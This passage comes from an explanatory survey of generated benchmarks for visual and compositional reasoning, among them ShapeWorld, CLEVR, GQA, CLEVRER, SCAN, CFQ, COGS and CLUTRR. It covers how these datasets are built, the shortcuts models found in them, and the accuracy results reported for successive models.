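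FiLM's accuracy did not drop without the map. Its layers combine neighboring parts of the picture, so it can compute relative positions step by step. When the researchers added such layers and FiLM's way of using the caption to the basic model, and introduced the caption early, accuracy on captions like "The leftmost square is red" rose to 94 percent. This finding is more useful than a ranking of models because it identifies a cause of the improvement.

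FiLM scored 77 percent here but failed in 2018. Kuhnle attributed the difference to different versions of the model, the data and the generator, and advised readers to compare scores only within one experiment.

### Does a network count to understand "most"?

One way to check whether most of the dots in a picture are red is to estimate how many are red and how many aren't, then compare the estimates. Another is to pair each red dot with one of another color and see which kind is left over. In 2009, the philosopher and linguist Paul Pietroski and colleagues showed people such pictures for a fifth of a second and concluded that people estimate and compare, even when pairing would work better.

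Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, ran a similar experiment on FiLM. They trained it on ordinary ShapeWorld pictures with captions about numbers and fractions, then tested it on captions like "More than half the shapes are red". In the test pictures, the two kinds of object were scattered at random, paired so that each sat next to one of the other kind, or placed on opposite sides. The table gives the percentage of correct answers as the numbers of the two kinds get closer to equal.

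| Arrangement | 1:2 | 3:4 | 5:6 | 7:8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 97 | 91 | 85 |
| In pairs | 99 | 96 | 90 | 82 |
| On opposite sides | 100 | 92 | 81 | 72 |

FiLM did not do best when the objects were already in pairs, which suggests that it wasn't pairing them. Its accuracy fell gradually as the ratio approached 1:1. This matches Weber's law, under which people's ability to distinguish two quantities depends on their ratio. An adult can tell 7 from 8 about 75 percent of the time. FiLM reached 75 percent accuracy at a ratio of about 9:10 for the random and paired pictures and about 6:7 for the separated ones.

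Kuhnle argued against a simpler explanation, that the training pictures rarely had nearly equal numbers. In that case, accuracy would have dropped suddenly, and a model trained on mixed captions, of which only about 8 percent concerned halves, should have lost more accuracy than one trained only on captions about halves. Neither happened, and the pattern also held for pictures with up to 21 objects, more than any in training.

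The results make it very unlikely that FiLM counts exactly. They are weaker evidence about whether it works as people do, because Weber's law also describes judgments of quantities that nobody could count, and the lower scores on separated objects show that layout matters too. *Neural Models of the Psychosemantics of 'Most'* (O'Sullivan and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019) adapted the same human experiment, including an equivalent of viewing time, to test whether neural networks could serve as models of human thinking.

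Researchers are still studying how models judge number. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark for current models that handle both images and text, starts from the same findings about human perception. It argues that a new test is needed because counting benchmarks made from crowded photographs make it hard to tell why a model failed, and because earlier work had not isolated factors such as the size and density of objects.

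### Checking captions that a model writes

In all these tests the program writes the caption and the model judges it. The roles can also be reversed, because the English Resource Grammar can turn a sentence into a graph as well as a graph into a sentence. This lets the program check whether a caption written by a model is true of the picture.

The usual measures of caption quality, such as BLEU and SPICE, compare a model's caption with captions that people wrote for the same picture. This works poorly when there are many good ways to describe a picture. If the reference caption is "A semicircle is below a gray triangle", the caption "A semicircle is to the left of a triangle" shares most of its words but may be false, while a true caption about two other objects shares few.

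Xie, Sherborne and colleagues (2019), in *Going Beneath the Surface*, replaced the comparison with three separate scores:

- Grammaticality is the share of captions that the grammar can convert into a ShapeWorld meaning.
- Truthfulness is the share of those captions that are true of the picture.
- Diversity is the number of different sentence patterns the model uses, divided by the number in the generator's own captions for the same pictures.

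The third score is necessary because a model could otherwise get perfect marks by writing "There is a shape" every time.

LRCN, a caption-writing model, was trained on several kinds of caption. After the early stages of training, its sentences were always grammatical. They were also always true when it was trained on simple captions about existence, but only about 45 to 60 percent were true when it was trained on captions about spatial relations, numbers or quantifiers. BLEU and SPICE scores were almost the same for the existence and spatial captions, although the share of true captions was about 40 percentage points lower for the spatial ones.

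The method needs a complete record of what is in the picture and sentences simple enough for the program to interpret. Photographs don't come with such a record, so Xie and colleagues proposed their scores to supplement the standard measures.

### Other uses of ShapeWorld

Other researchers have used ShapeWorld to generate controlled data for their own studies. Kuhnle's thesis describes work by Jacob Andreas and colleagues, who used its pictures and captions to study whether learning from descriptions helps a model learn to classify images. In 2019, Laura Graesser and colleagues used it to study how a language might arise in games between neural networks. In these games, one network is given a target from among several objects and has to signal it to another network using symbols that have no meaning at first. The networks could exploit any accidental pattern in the pictures to communicate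 more efficiently than they otherwise would, so the researchers needed to control what the pictures contained.

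## How does CLEVR generate questions about pictures?

CLEVR questions take several steps to answer. To find the color of "the cube behind the cylinder", someone has to find the cylinder, look behind it, pick out the cube and name its color. Johnson and colleagues, at Stanford University and Facebook AI Research, designed the generator to store these steps as a small program with each question. Running the program on the world state produces the answer. The program also shows which kinds of reasoning the question involves, so researchers can sort a model's mistakes by the steps the questions require.

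### SHAPES, a smaller predecessor

In *Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas and colleagues introduced SHAPES, a set of pictures of colored shapes with questions that combine two to four properties or relations. For example, a question might be whether a red shape is above a circle. *Learning to Reason* (2017), by some of the same researchers, describes the pictures as 3-by-3 grids. Every answer is yes or no, which was meant to stop models from doing well by guessing the most common answer, but this works only if the two answers are about equally common.

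SHAPES pairs each of its 244 questions with 64 pictures. Kabir, Haque and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms*, consider the dataset too small for anything except diagnosing a model's spatial reasoning.

Andreas and colleagues built SHAPES to test module networks, which assemble a new neural network for each question out of small reusable parts. One part might find the red things in a picture, and another might move attention to the area above them. Some systems that later solved CLEVR use the same idea.

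### From a scene to an answer

CLEVR's world has three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder), two sizes, eight colors and two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber). The generator places three to ten objects at random and records the properties and position of each. It also records which objects are left of, right of, in front of and behind which others. Johnson and colleagues call this record a *scene graph*.

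The 3D graphics program Blender then draws the scene, with small random changes to the positions of the lights and camera. The generator makes sure that objects don't intersect and that each is at least partly visible. It also leaves a small gap between the centers of any two objects in the picture, so that it's clear which one is on the left. One object is behind another if it is farther along the camera's line of sight, measured on the ground.

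CLEVR's programs combine simple functions that select objects, follow a relation from one object to others, count, compare, or report a property. In one of the paper's example scenes, a small brown cube is at the front, a gray cylinder is behind it, and a large brown cube is at the back. The table shows each step of the program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" on this scene.

| Function | Result |
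|---|---|
| Take the whole scene | small cube, cylinder, large cube |
| Keep the cylinders | cylinder |
| Check that there is exactly one | cylinder |
| Find everything behind it | large cube |
| Keep the cubes | large cube |
| Check that there is exactly one | large cube |
| Report its color | brown |

If the scene had two cylinders, the first check would fail and the generator would not use the question. Programs can also branch. To count the objects that are either small cylinders or metal, a program selects the small cylinders and the metal objects separately, merges the two sets and counts the result.

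### Ninety question families

Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 *question families*, each with one program template and an average of four sentence templates. One sentence template is "How many [color] [material] things are there?" If the generator fills the color slot with "red" and leaves the material slot empty, the question becomes "How many red things are there?", and the generator drops the program's step for selecting a material. Paid workers reworded the researchers' sentences to add variety, and the generator swaps in synonyms such as "ball" for "sphere" and "shiny" for "metal".

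Most ways of filling the slots produce bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is *ill-posed* if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because it has no single answer. The same question is *degenerate* if the scene has only one cube, because a model can then answer it without finding the sphere.

The generator fills a question's slots one at a time with a depth-first search, checking the scene as it goes. If the scene has no sphere, for example, it skips every question that mentions one. Filling all the slots at random and then checking the result would take too long. A description can include or omit a size, a color, a material and a shape, so there are 3 × 9 × 3 × 4 = 324 possible descriptions of an object. A question with two descriptions and one of the four spatial relations therefore has 324 × 4 × 324 possible versions, or about 420,000, and many CLEVR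 questions mention more objects.

The last step is rejection sampling within each question family. Questions in a family share much of their wording, so a model could otherwise learn to link the wording to an answer.

### What balancing left behind

Two partial-input baselines show how well this worked. One always gives the most common answer for the question type, and the other is an LSTM that receives only the question. On questions about whether something exists, the first scored 50 percent and the LSTM 60 percent.

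Johnson and colleagues suspected that the LSTM was using question length. A scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube, so the answer to a more detailed question is more often "no". Balancing each family doesn't remove this pattern, because the same family can produce questions with more or less detail.

A scene has at most ten objects, and most counting questions concern only some of them, so large answers are hard to produce. The generator therefore makes the answers more evenly distributed, though not perfectly so. On these questions, the LSTM scored 42 percent, and always giving the most common answer scored 35 percent.

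The LSTM also had an advantage on questions about which of two groups is larger. In a 2017 rerun, it scored 73 percent on "fewer" questions and 72 percent on "more" questions, although the most common answer scored only about 51 percent. Longer descriptions tend to fit fewer objects, so comparing the lengths of the two descriptions can help. (The makers of RAVEN, a later set of generated picture puzzles, left a much larger shortcut.)

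Some early scores are less impressive when compared with these baselines. On counting, the best of the first models scored 52 percent, only ten percentage points above a model that never received the picture.

### Steps a question doesn't need

The programs also let the researchers check whether a question needs all of its steps. When both cubes in a scene are brown, a model can correctly answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder.

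To find such cases, Johnson and colleagues remove functions from the program, starting with the innermost, and check whether the answer changes. The shortened programs may refer to several objects at once, so the researchers relax rules such as the "exactly one" check, which then lets any number of objects through.

1. Without the step that keeps the cylinders, the program looks for anything that is behind something else. It finds the cylinder and the large cube, keeps the cube and answers "brown".
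2. Without the "behind" step, it keeps both cubes and still answers "brown".
3. Without the step that keeps the cubes, it reports the colors of all three objects, brown and gray. The answer has changed, so this step is necessary.

The *effective question* is the shortest program that gives the same answer, here "What color is the cube?" It has four functions instead of the original seven. The original question is still fair, because nobody could tell which cube it means without the mention of the cylinder.

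On questions about an object's properties, the models' accuracy fell as the effective questions got longer, but not as the full programs did. If only the length of the full programs had been measured, long chains of reasoning would have seemed to give the models no trouble. The effective question depends on the scene, so the same sentence can be hard with one picture and easy with another.

The second diagnostic identifies questions that a model can answer without comparing two objects' positions. Suppose a question is about the purple cube in front of a yellow sphere, and the only purple cube is in the lower half of the picture. A model can find the cube by looking there and ignoring the sphere. The researchers changed the relation functions so that "in front of" returned everything in the lower half of the picture, whatever the other object was. If the answer stayed the same, the question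 did not require the comparison.

When Johnson and colleagues left these questions out, the best model's accuracy on questions about properties fell significantly. On questions about existence, no model did better than always giving the most common answer. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial words mean.

### What the first models got wrong

Johnson and colleagues compared six methods. The best was a stacked attention model, which processes the picture with one network and the question with an LSTM, then gives more weight to some parts of the picture before choosing an answer. Paid workers also answered 5,500 of the test questions, with three workers voting on each. They were right 92.6 percent of the time and scored lowest on questions about numbers.

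All the models scored about 50 percent, the level of chance, on questions that compare properties, such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" The stacked attention model was good at identifying the properties of a single object, so Johnson and colleagues attributed its poor comparisons to a lack of short-term memory. They suggested that its attention mechanism could not handle two objects at once.

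A later experiment weakens that explanation. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) replaced the model's final linear step with a small nonlinear network, and the model's accuracy on these questions rose to 70–72 percent. Checking whether two properties match resembles XOR, as bAbI's yes-or-no questions do, and a linear step can't compute XOR. The test correctly showed where the model was failing, but the researchers had to change the model to learn more about why.

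Some CLEVR questions form a chain, such as one about the cylinder left of a cube that is left of a sphere. Others form a tree, such as one about the object that is both left of a cube and in front of a sphere. Both examples use two spatial relations, but the tree requires a model to find two sets of objects and then the objects in both. On questions about properties, the stacked attention model scored 92 percent on chains and 74 percent on trees.

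Johnson and colleagues also generated a version of CLEVR in which the training images contain only gray, blue, brown or yellow cubes and only red, green, purple or cyan cylinders. In the shifted test, cubes and cylinders swap colors. Spheres can be any color in both.

When asked for the color of a cube or cylinder, the stacked attention model scored 85 percent on the original palettes and 51 percent on the swapped ones. It seems to have learned which colors each shape usually has. The swap had not made the colors harder to recognize, since accuracy on the colors of spheres was about the same in both tests. The model's accuracy on the materials of cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90 to 81 percent.

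### How researchers solved CLEVR

The original module networks did not work well on CLEVR because they used handwritten rules to turn a question into a network. When the rules couldn't parse a question, the system fell back on a default network, which happened for 7.8 percent of a sample of questions about photographs and 28.9 percent of a sample from CLEVR. *Learning to Reason* replaced the rules with a learned component and reached 83.7 percent accuracy on CLEVR.

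The system from *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* has one part that translates the question into a program and another that builds a network with a small module for each function in the program. Each module has to learn how to do its job, such as finding red objects, because nobody specifies the method. The system scored 96.9 percent, above the paid workers' 92.6 percent.

The researchers trained the model on all 700,000 of the generator's programs, which gave it the reasoning steps as well as the answers. It scored 95.4 percent when trained with 18,000 programs and 88.6 percent with 9,000. Questions that people write about photographs don't come with such programs.

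Models trained only on the answers soon did as well. The relation network scored 95.5 percent, FiLM 97.6 percent, and MAC, which answers through a series of attention steps, 98.9 percent.

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, then reached 99.8 percent by separating perception from reasoning. Their system has three parts:

- A scene parser turns the picture into a list of objects with their shapes, colors, sizes, materials and positions.
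- A question parser turns the question into a program.
- An executor, written in ordinary Python, runs the program on the list.

The question parser needed only 270 example programs, three from each question family, before it learned the rest from questions and answers. With one example from each family, the whole system scored 74.4 percent.

However, the researchers wrote the system's executor, and its functions match the ones CLEVR uses, so the 99.8 percent is not evidence that the system learned to reason. The system learns to interpret the pictures and sentences, but it is otherwise close to the handwritten system that Johnson and colleagues warned about in 2016. Its score suggests that most of CLEVR's difficulty disappears once a system has an accurate world state and the right program.

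Yi and colleagues also checked the programs and found that the 2017 system recovered only about half of the correct ones when it learned from 9,000 examples. It often reached the right answer with a long, wrong program, which is possible partly because many questions don't need all their steps.

### The solved models and the swapped colors

Models with near-perfect scores did worse on the shifted test. The table gives the overall accuracy, in percent, of models trained on the original palettes.

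| Model | Original palettes | Swapped palettes |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention | 80.3 | 68.7 |
| Learned programs (2017) | 96.6 | 73.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 |
| Neural-Symbolic VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| Neural-Symbolic VQA, shapes from gray pictures | 99.6 | 98.4 |

The system with the highest score on the original palettes did worst on the swapped ones. Yi and colleagues could find the reason because the system's parts are separate. The network that identified shapes had learned to use color as a clue, so it could mistake a red cube for a cylinder. When they trained this network on gray pictures, the system scored 98.4 percent on the swapped palettes without seeing any of them in training. The fix worked because the researchers knew that color was the problem, and a shift they hadn't anticipated would be harder to prepare for.

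Johnson and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic difficulty. If a model never sees a red cube in training, it can learn a meaning of "red" that depends on shape as well as color and still fits every example. The low scores show that the models did not learn the meaning people would choose, but the training data did not require them to.

When the 2017 system trained only on short questions, it scored 95.9 percent on short questions and 55.3 percent on long ones, because the programs it wrote for the long ones were too short. The simpler stacked attention model scored 64.3 percent on the long questions. *CLOSURE* (2019) later tested whether models with 97 to 99 percent accuracy could answer questions that combine CLEVR's familiar phrases in new ways.

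### Models that never trained on CLEVR

Current vision-language models, which learn from huge collections of text and images, can answer CLEVR questions without further training. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tested one such model, the openly available InternVL2.5. The table compares its accuracy with earlier results.

| Question type | Stacked attention | People | Neural-Symbolic VQA | InternVL2.5, no CLEVR training |
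|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 77.9 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 87.1 |
| Counting | 59.7 | 86.7 | 99.7 | 74.6 |
| Comparing numbers | 75.1 | 86.4 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| Comparing properties | 70.8 | 96.0 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| Reporting a property | 80.9 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 73.2 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 90.3 |

The first models did worst at comparing properties, but InternVL2.5 did best in that category and worst at counting. *Counting Circuits* (2026) tested three popular vision-language models on even simpler generated pictures, with one to ten dots or polygons on a white background. All three made many errors on this task, which people can do perfectly.

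Kamali and Kordjamshidi's system, NePTune, uses a language model to write a Python program for each question and InternVL2.5 to judge simple facts, such as whether an object is blue. This raised the overall score to 92.7 percent and the counting score to 87.1 percent, but lowered the score on comparing properties to 91.9 percent. Systems trained on CLEVR still scored above 99 percent.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared systems that combine a network with a handwritten reasoning program. Some used a network trained for the task, and others prompted a general model to describe the picture. On CLEVR, the best prompted system beat the best trained one by 15 percentage points.

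They also looked at questions that a trained system, Scallop, got right and the prompted one got wrong. Scallop had described the objects correctly in only 14 percent of these cases. In one, it labeled a large blue sphere as small, but the question's program did not involve the sphere, so the error again had no effect on the answer.

Scores from models not specifically trained on CLEVR have another weakness. Researchers have had access to the dataset for years, so a general model may have learned from it. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) observe that benchmarks of this generation guard against shortcuts but keep a fixed, public test set.

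Researchers now also use CLEVR and its generator for training data. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) used CLEVR to train a small model to break questions into smaller ones. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) added five shapes, including a cross and a pentagon, and generated about a million new scenes.

### GQA: the same method with photographs

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied CLEVR's method to photographs. It started from Visual Genome, whose photographs people had annotated with objects, properties and relations. Software used these annotations as scene graphs to generate 22 million questions, each with its own functional program. Hudson and Manning could also adjust how evenly the answers were distributed.

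GQA's pictures and vocabulary are far more varied than CLEVR's. But its questions are generated from annotations of existing photographs, so a missing or mistaken annotation can make the answer key wrong. On GQA, people scored 89.3 percent, the best models of the time 54.1 percent, and an LSTM given only the question 42.1 percent, so using the photographs added only 12 points.

The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) points out that the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 was trained on GQA's training questions, so its GQA test score does not show how well it would do on an unfamiliar dataset.

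### CLEVRER: the same objects in motion

*CLEVRER* (2019) replaced the still pictures with videos of colliding objects. It has 20,000 videos and about 305,000 questions, each with a program that works on events as well as objects. About 220,000 of the questions are descriptive, for example about an object's color or whether two objects collide. The other three types, as *Think before You Simulate* (2025) defines them, require more:

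- Explanatory questions are about whether an object or a collision caused a later event.
- Predictive questions concern collisions that may follow once the video is over.
- Counterfactual questions concern the collisions that would occur without one of the objects.

The answer to every CLEVR question is visible in the picture. CLEVRER, a successor that uses videos, also includes predictive and counterfactual questions, whose answers are not in the video, so a model has to work out how the objects would move.

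*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on these three types, using 1,000 videos and 4,280 questions. A month later, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a second system of their own in *Asking the World*. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, meaning that the model judged every option correctly.

| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual | All three |
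|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 7.2 | 25.4 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, question only | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.9 | 61.8 | 25.4 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 | 67.2 |
| PhysMind | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| Asking the World | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 | 80.8 |

The question-only model did no better than random guessing on predictive and counterfactual questions, but it scored 27 percent on explanatory ones, where guessing scores 7 percent. Some explanatory questions must therefore be partly answerable from their wording. The model hadn't been trained on CLEVRER, and a model trained on it might find more shortcuts.

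The strict scoring makes models look further from perfect. GPT-5.5 judged 77 percent of the counterfactual options correctly, but got every option right on only 51 percent of the questions. It received only eight frames from each video, while the Gemini models received the video itself, so the comparison is not exact and GPT-5.5 might do better with more frames.

PhysMind and Asking the World both use Gemini 3 Flash, and neither trained on CLEVRER. They reconstruct the objects in the video and adjust their physical properties until the simulated motion matches the video. To answer a counterfactual question, they remove the object in question and rerun the simulation. Like Neural-Symbolic VQA, they do well by rebuilding something close to the generator's world state and computing the answer from it. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on counterfactual questions from 16.6 to as much as 75.2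 percent.

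## Can generated tests check whether a model combines known parts in new ways?

People who learn a new verb, "to dax", immediately understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax". A generator is well suited to testing whether a model can do the same, because its author knows every part and every rule for combining parts. The author can put all the parts into the training data, withhold chosen combinations, and test the model on those. ShapeWorld's held-out pairs and CLEVR's swapped palettes do this on a small scale, and it is the whole purpose of several later tests.

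The question of whether neural networks can combine known parts in new ways is older than these datasets. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", since both sentences combine the same parts by the same rules. Fodor and others doubted that neural networks could work this way, because they thought the networks learned associations instead of rules.

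### SCAN: turning commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN to test neural networks. The model receives a command, such as "jump twice", and must write the matching actions, JUMP JUMP. The grammar uses 13 words and six actions and produces 20,910 commands.

Each word has a fixed meaning. "Left" adds a left turn before an action, "opposite left" adds two left turns, and "around left" repeats the turn and the action four times. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever they apply to. "And" joins two commands in order, and "after" reverses the order. The table shows the translation of "jump opposite left after walk around left".

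| Part of the command | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk around left | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| the second part, then the first, because of "after" | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP |

Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. They split the commands between training and testing in several ways. The table gives the best accuracy for each split, in percent.

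| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8 |
| Longer commands with "turn left", which appeared only alone in training | 90.3 |
| Longer commands with "jump", which appeared only alone in training | 1.2 |

The random test was easy. A network trained on only 4 percent of the commands got about 93 percent of the rest right. But when the training data included "jump" only as a command by itself, along with every kind of command with "walk", "run" and "look", the networks could not handle "jump twice".

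"Turn left" was easier because the training examples also included its action, LTURN, in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, while JUMP appeared only by itself. Lake and Baroni also compared one network's internal representations of the commands, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

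Adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training data helped gradually. With eight of them the network scored 38 percent on the others, and with 32 it scored 88 percent. Lake and Baroni argued that a learner with a rule such as

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

would need only the meaning of "jump", and concluded that the networks could not extract such rules.

The test with long commands is harder to interpret because it withholds one particular combination as well as long answers. "Walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left thrice" takes 24 and can never appear in training data limited to 22. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80 percent of the test commands contain this pattern. Some of the difficulty is also in knowing when to stop. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network's answers to have the right length, its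 accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent.

### CFQ: measuring how new the combinations are

Lake and Baroni chose by intuition which commands to withhold. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to calculate how much the test data differ from the training data. They applied it to their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which has 239,357 questions such as "Which costume designer of E.T. married Mannequin's cinematographer?" The model must translate each question into a query for Freebase, a large database of facts.

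CFQ's generator uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and records which rules produced each question. Keysers and colleagues call the single rules *atoms* and the combinations of rules *compounds*. In a good test of compositional generalization, the atoms are about equally common in training and testing, while the compounds differ as much as possible. They measure both differences with the same formula:

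D = 1 − Σₖ pₖᵃ qₖ¹⁻ᵃ

pₖ is item k's share of the training data, and qₖ is its share of the test data. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets share no items. The exponent a is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

Suppose the questions use two verbs and two sentence patterns, in these proportions:

| Question | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed Inception? | 45% | 5% |
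| Did Nolan produce Goldfinger? | 45% | 5% |
| Who produced Inception? | 5% | 45% |
| Did Nolan direct Goldfinger? | 5% | 45% |

Each verb makes up half of both sets, so the divergence for the verbs is

1 − (0.5⁰·⁵ × 0.5⁰·⁵ + 0.5⁰·⁵ × 0.5⁰·⁵) = 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.

The same is true of the two patterns. For the four combinations, the divergence is

1 − (2 × 0.45⁰·¹ × 0.05⁰·⁹ + 2 × 0.05⁰·¹ × 0.45⁰·⁹) ≈ 0.15.

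Now remove the last two questions from the training data, so that the first two make up 50 percent each. The verbs and patterns are still perfectly balanced, but the divergence of the combinations rises to

1 − 2 × 0.5⁰·¹ × 0.05⁰·⁹ ≈ 0.87.

The small exponent has this effect on purpose. Whether a combination appears in training at all matters much more than how often it appears.

A program builds each test by assigning questions one at a time to the training or test set, keeping atom divergence at or below about 0.02 and making compound divergence as large as it can. On CFQ this produced three splits with compound divergences of about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM and two versions of the Transformer, and all three scored over 97 percent on a random split but between 15 and 19 percent on the divergent ones. On SCAN, split in the same way, they scored between 1 and 6 percent.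 Compound divergence predicted accuracy far better than differences in length did, and Keysers and colleagues concluded that it seems to capture the core difficulty.

Accuracy can rise even when the divergence between training and test data rises. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, added up to 90 nonsense verbs to SCAN's training data and kept the test the same. The divergence rose because the new verbs do not occur in the test, but accuracy on "jump" also rose, from almost nothing to as much as 93 percent. The formula measures how different two sets are, and some differences make the training data more useful.

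### COGS: working out what a sentence means

SCAN's commands cover very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, used a larger grammar and had models translate sentences into logical formulas. For example, "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The agent is the one who eats and the theme is what gets eaten. Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

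The training data have 21 kinds of gap. For some, the test puts a word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is only ever a subject in training, but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog." For others, the test puts a phrase in a new position. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" are only ever objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test also uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned."

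LSTMs and Transformers scored 96 to 99 percent on new sentences of the kinds seen in training, but 16 to 35 percent on sentences with combinations missing from training. They correctly handled some sentences that used words in new roles. They scored zero or nearly zero on sentences with phrases in new places and on those with deeper nesting, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". A Transformer five times as large did no better.

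### CLUTRR: longer chains of relatives

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tested chains of reasoning with stories about families. In one, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and calls his brother, Boyd, who takes his son, Jim, to a baseball game. The model must work out how Brett and Jim are related. Boyd is also Brett's son, so Brett is Jim's grandfather.

The generator invents a family and picks a relationship to be the answer. It then works backward, repeatedly replacing one fact with two that imply it, until it has the required number of facts. Paid workers wrote 6,016 short passages from such facts, and the generator changes the names and joins passages to make longer stories. Models were trained on chains of two and three steps and tested on chains of up to ten.

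Every model's accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. On stories of two or three steps, the models given the text scored between 37 and 67 percent, while a graph network given the family facts directly scored 100 percent. The gap mostly came from the language. When Sinha and colleagues used the same workers' passages in training and testing, the text models were competitive with the graph network. So the text models' low scores on the main test are weak evidence that they could not combine family relations.

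### How later systems closed the gaps

Researchers first tried specially designed models. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that processes the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. The network did much better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Other systems inferred SCAN's grammar rules in symbolic form and scored 100 percent.

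Another approach, data augmentation, makes extra training examples by recombining existing ones. It can be very effective, but Moisio and colleagues point out that many of these methods work by reconstructing examples like those in the test, so the model no longer needs to generalize.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a large language model on SCAN without training it on the task. They gave it eight examples of how to split a command into simpler ones and 14 examples of translations. For "look around right thrice and walk twice", the model first lists "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates them in order, with its earlier answers in the prompt. This method scored 99.7 percent on the long commands, while the same model scored 16 percent with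 the 14 translations alone.

CFQ questions are harder to split up because the translation of a phrase depends on the rest of the question. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had the model analyze each sentence's grammar and then chose solved examples with similar parts. They needed only about 1 percent of CFQ's training questions for the pool of examples.

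Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two small open language models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the tests' own training data. They trained every version to reproduce the correct outputs, then trained some further with a reward for each complete answer, which usually raised scores by a few percentage points. The table compares the results, in percent.

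| Test | First networks | Best specialized systems by 2022 | Prompted language model (2022) | Small trained language models (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, long commands | 20.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 12–23 |
| CFQ, divergent sets | 15–19 | under 91 | 95 | 79–84 |
| COGS, gaps | 16–35 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 81–84 |

The SCAN row is the most surprising. The 2026 models had learned from vast amounts of ordinary text, but after training on short commands they did little better on long ones than the 2017 networks. Unlike the others, the prompted model was shown how to break a command into parts.

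gSCAN, which *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced, moves the commands into a grid world, where the right actions depend on the objects present. About a year and a half later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a general-purpose Transformer did well on most of its tests and beat more specialized designs. They traced many of the remaining errors to combining words, a problem that exists without the grid too.

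### Does failure show that a model lacks rules?

People fail some of these tests too. Paid workers with limited time got more than 70 percent of CLUTRR stories right when the chain had up to three steps, but only 40 to 50 percent when it was longer. Trained annotators with unlimited time got all of them right. People who know what a grandfather is can still lose track of a long chain, so a model's errors on long chains don't prove that it lacks the rules.

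Some of the failures are on inputs short enough for people to understand. COGS nests phrases up to 12 levels deep, which people would struggle with, but the models got at most 3 percent right even at three to five levels. Models also failed on "jump twice", which is only two words long.

Another possibility is that the training data don't contain enough evidence for the rule. Lake and Baroni accepted this about "jump", since nothing in the training data showed that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), by some of the same researchers, divides SCAN in new ways that avoid the problem. The networks practiced "jump", "around" and "right" in other combinations before being tested on "jump around right". They generalized considerably better, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to combine words systematically.

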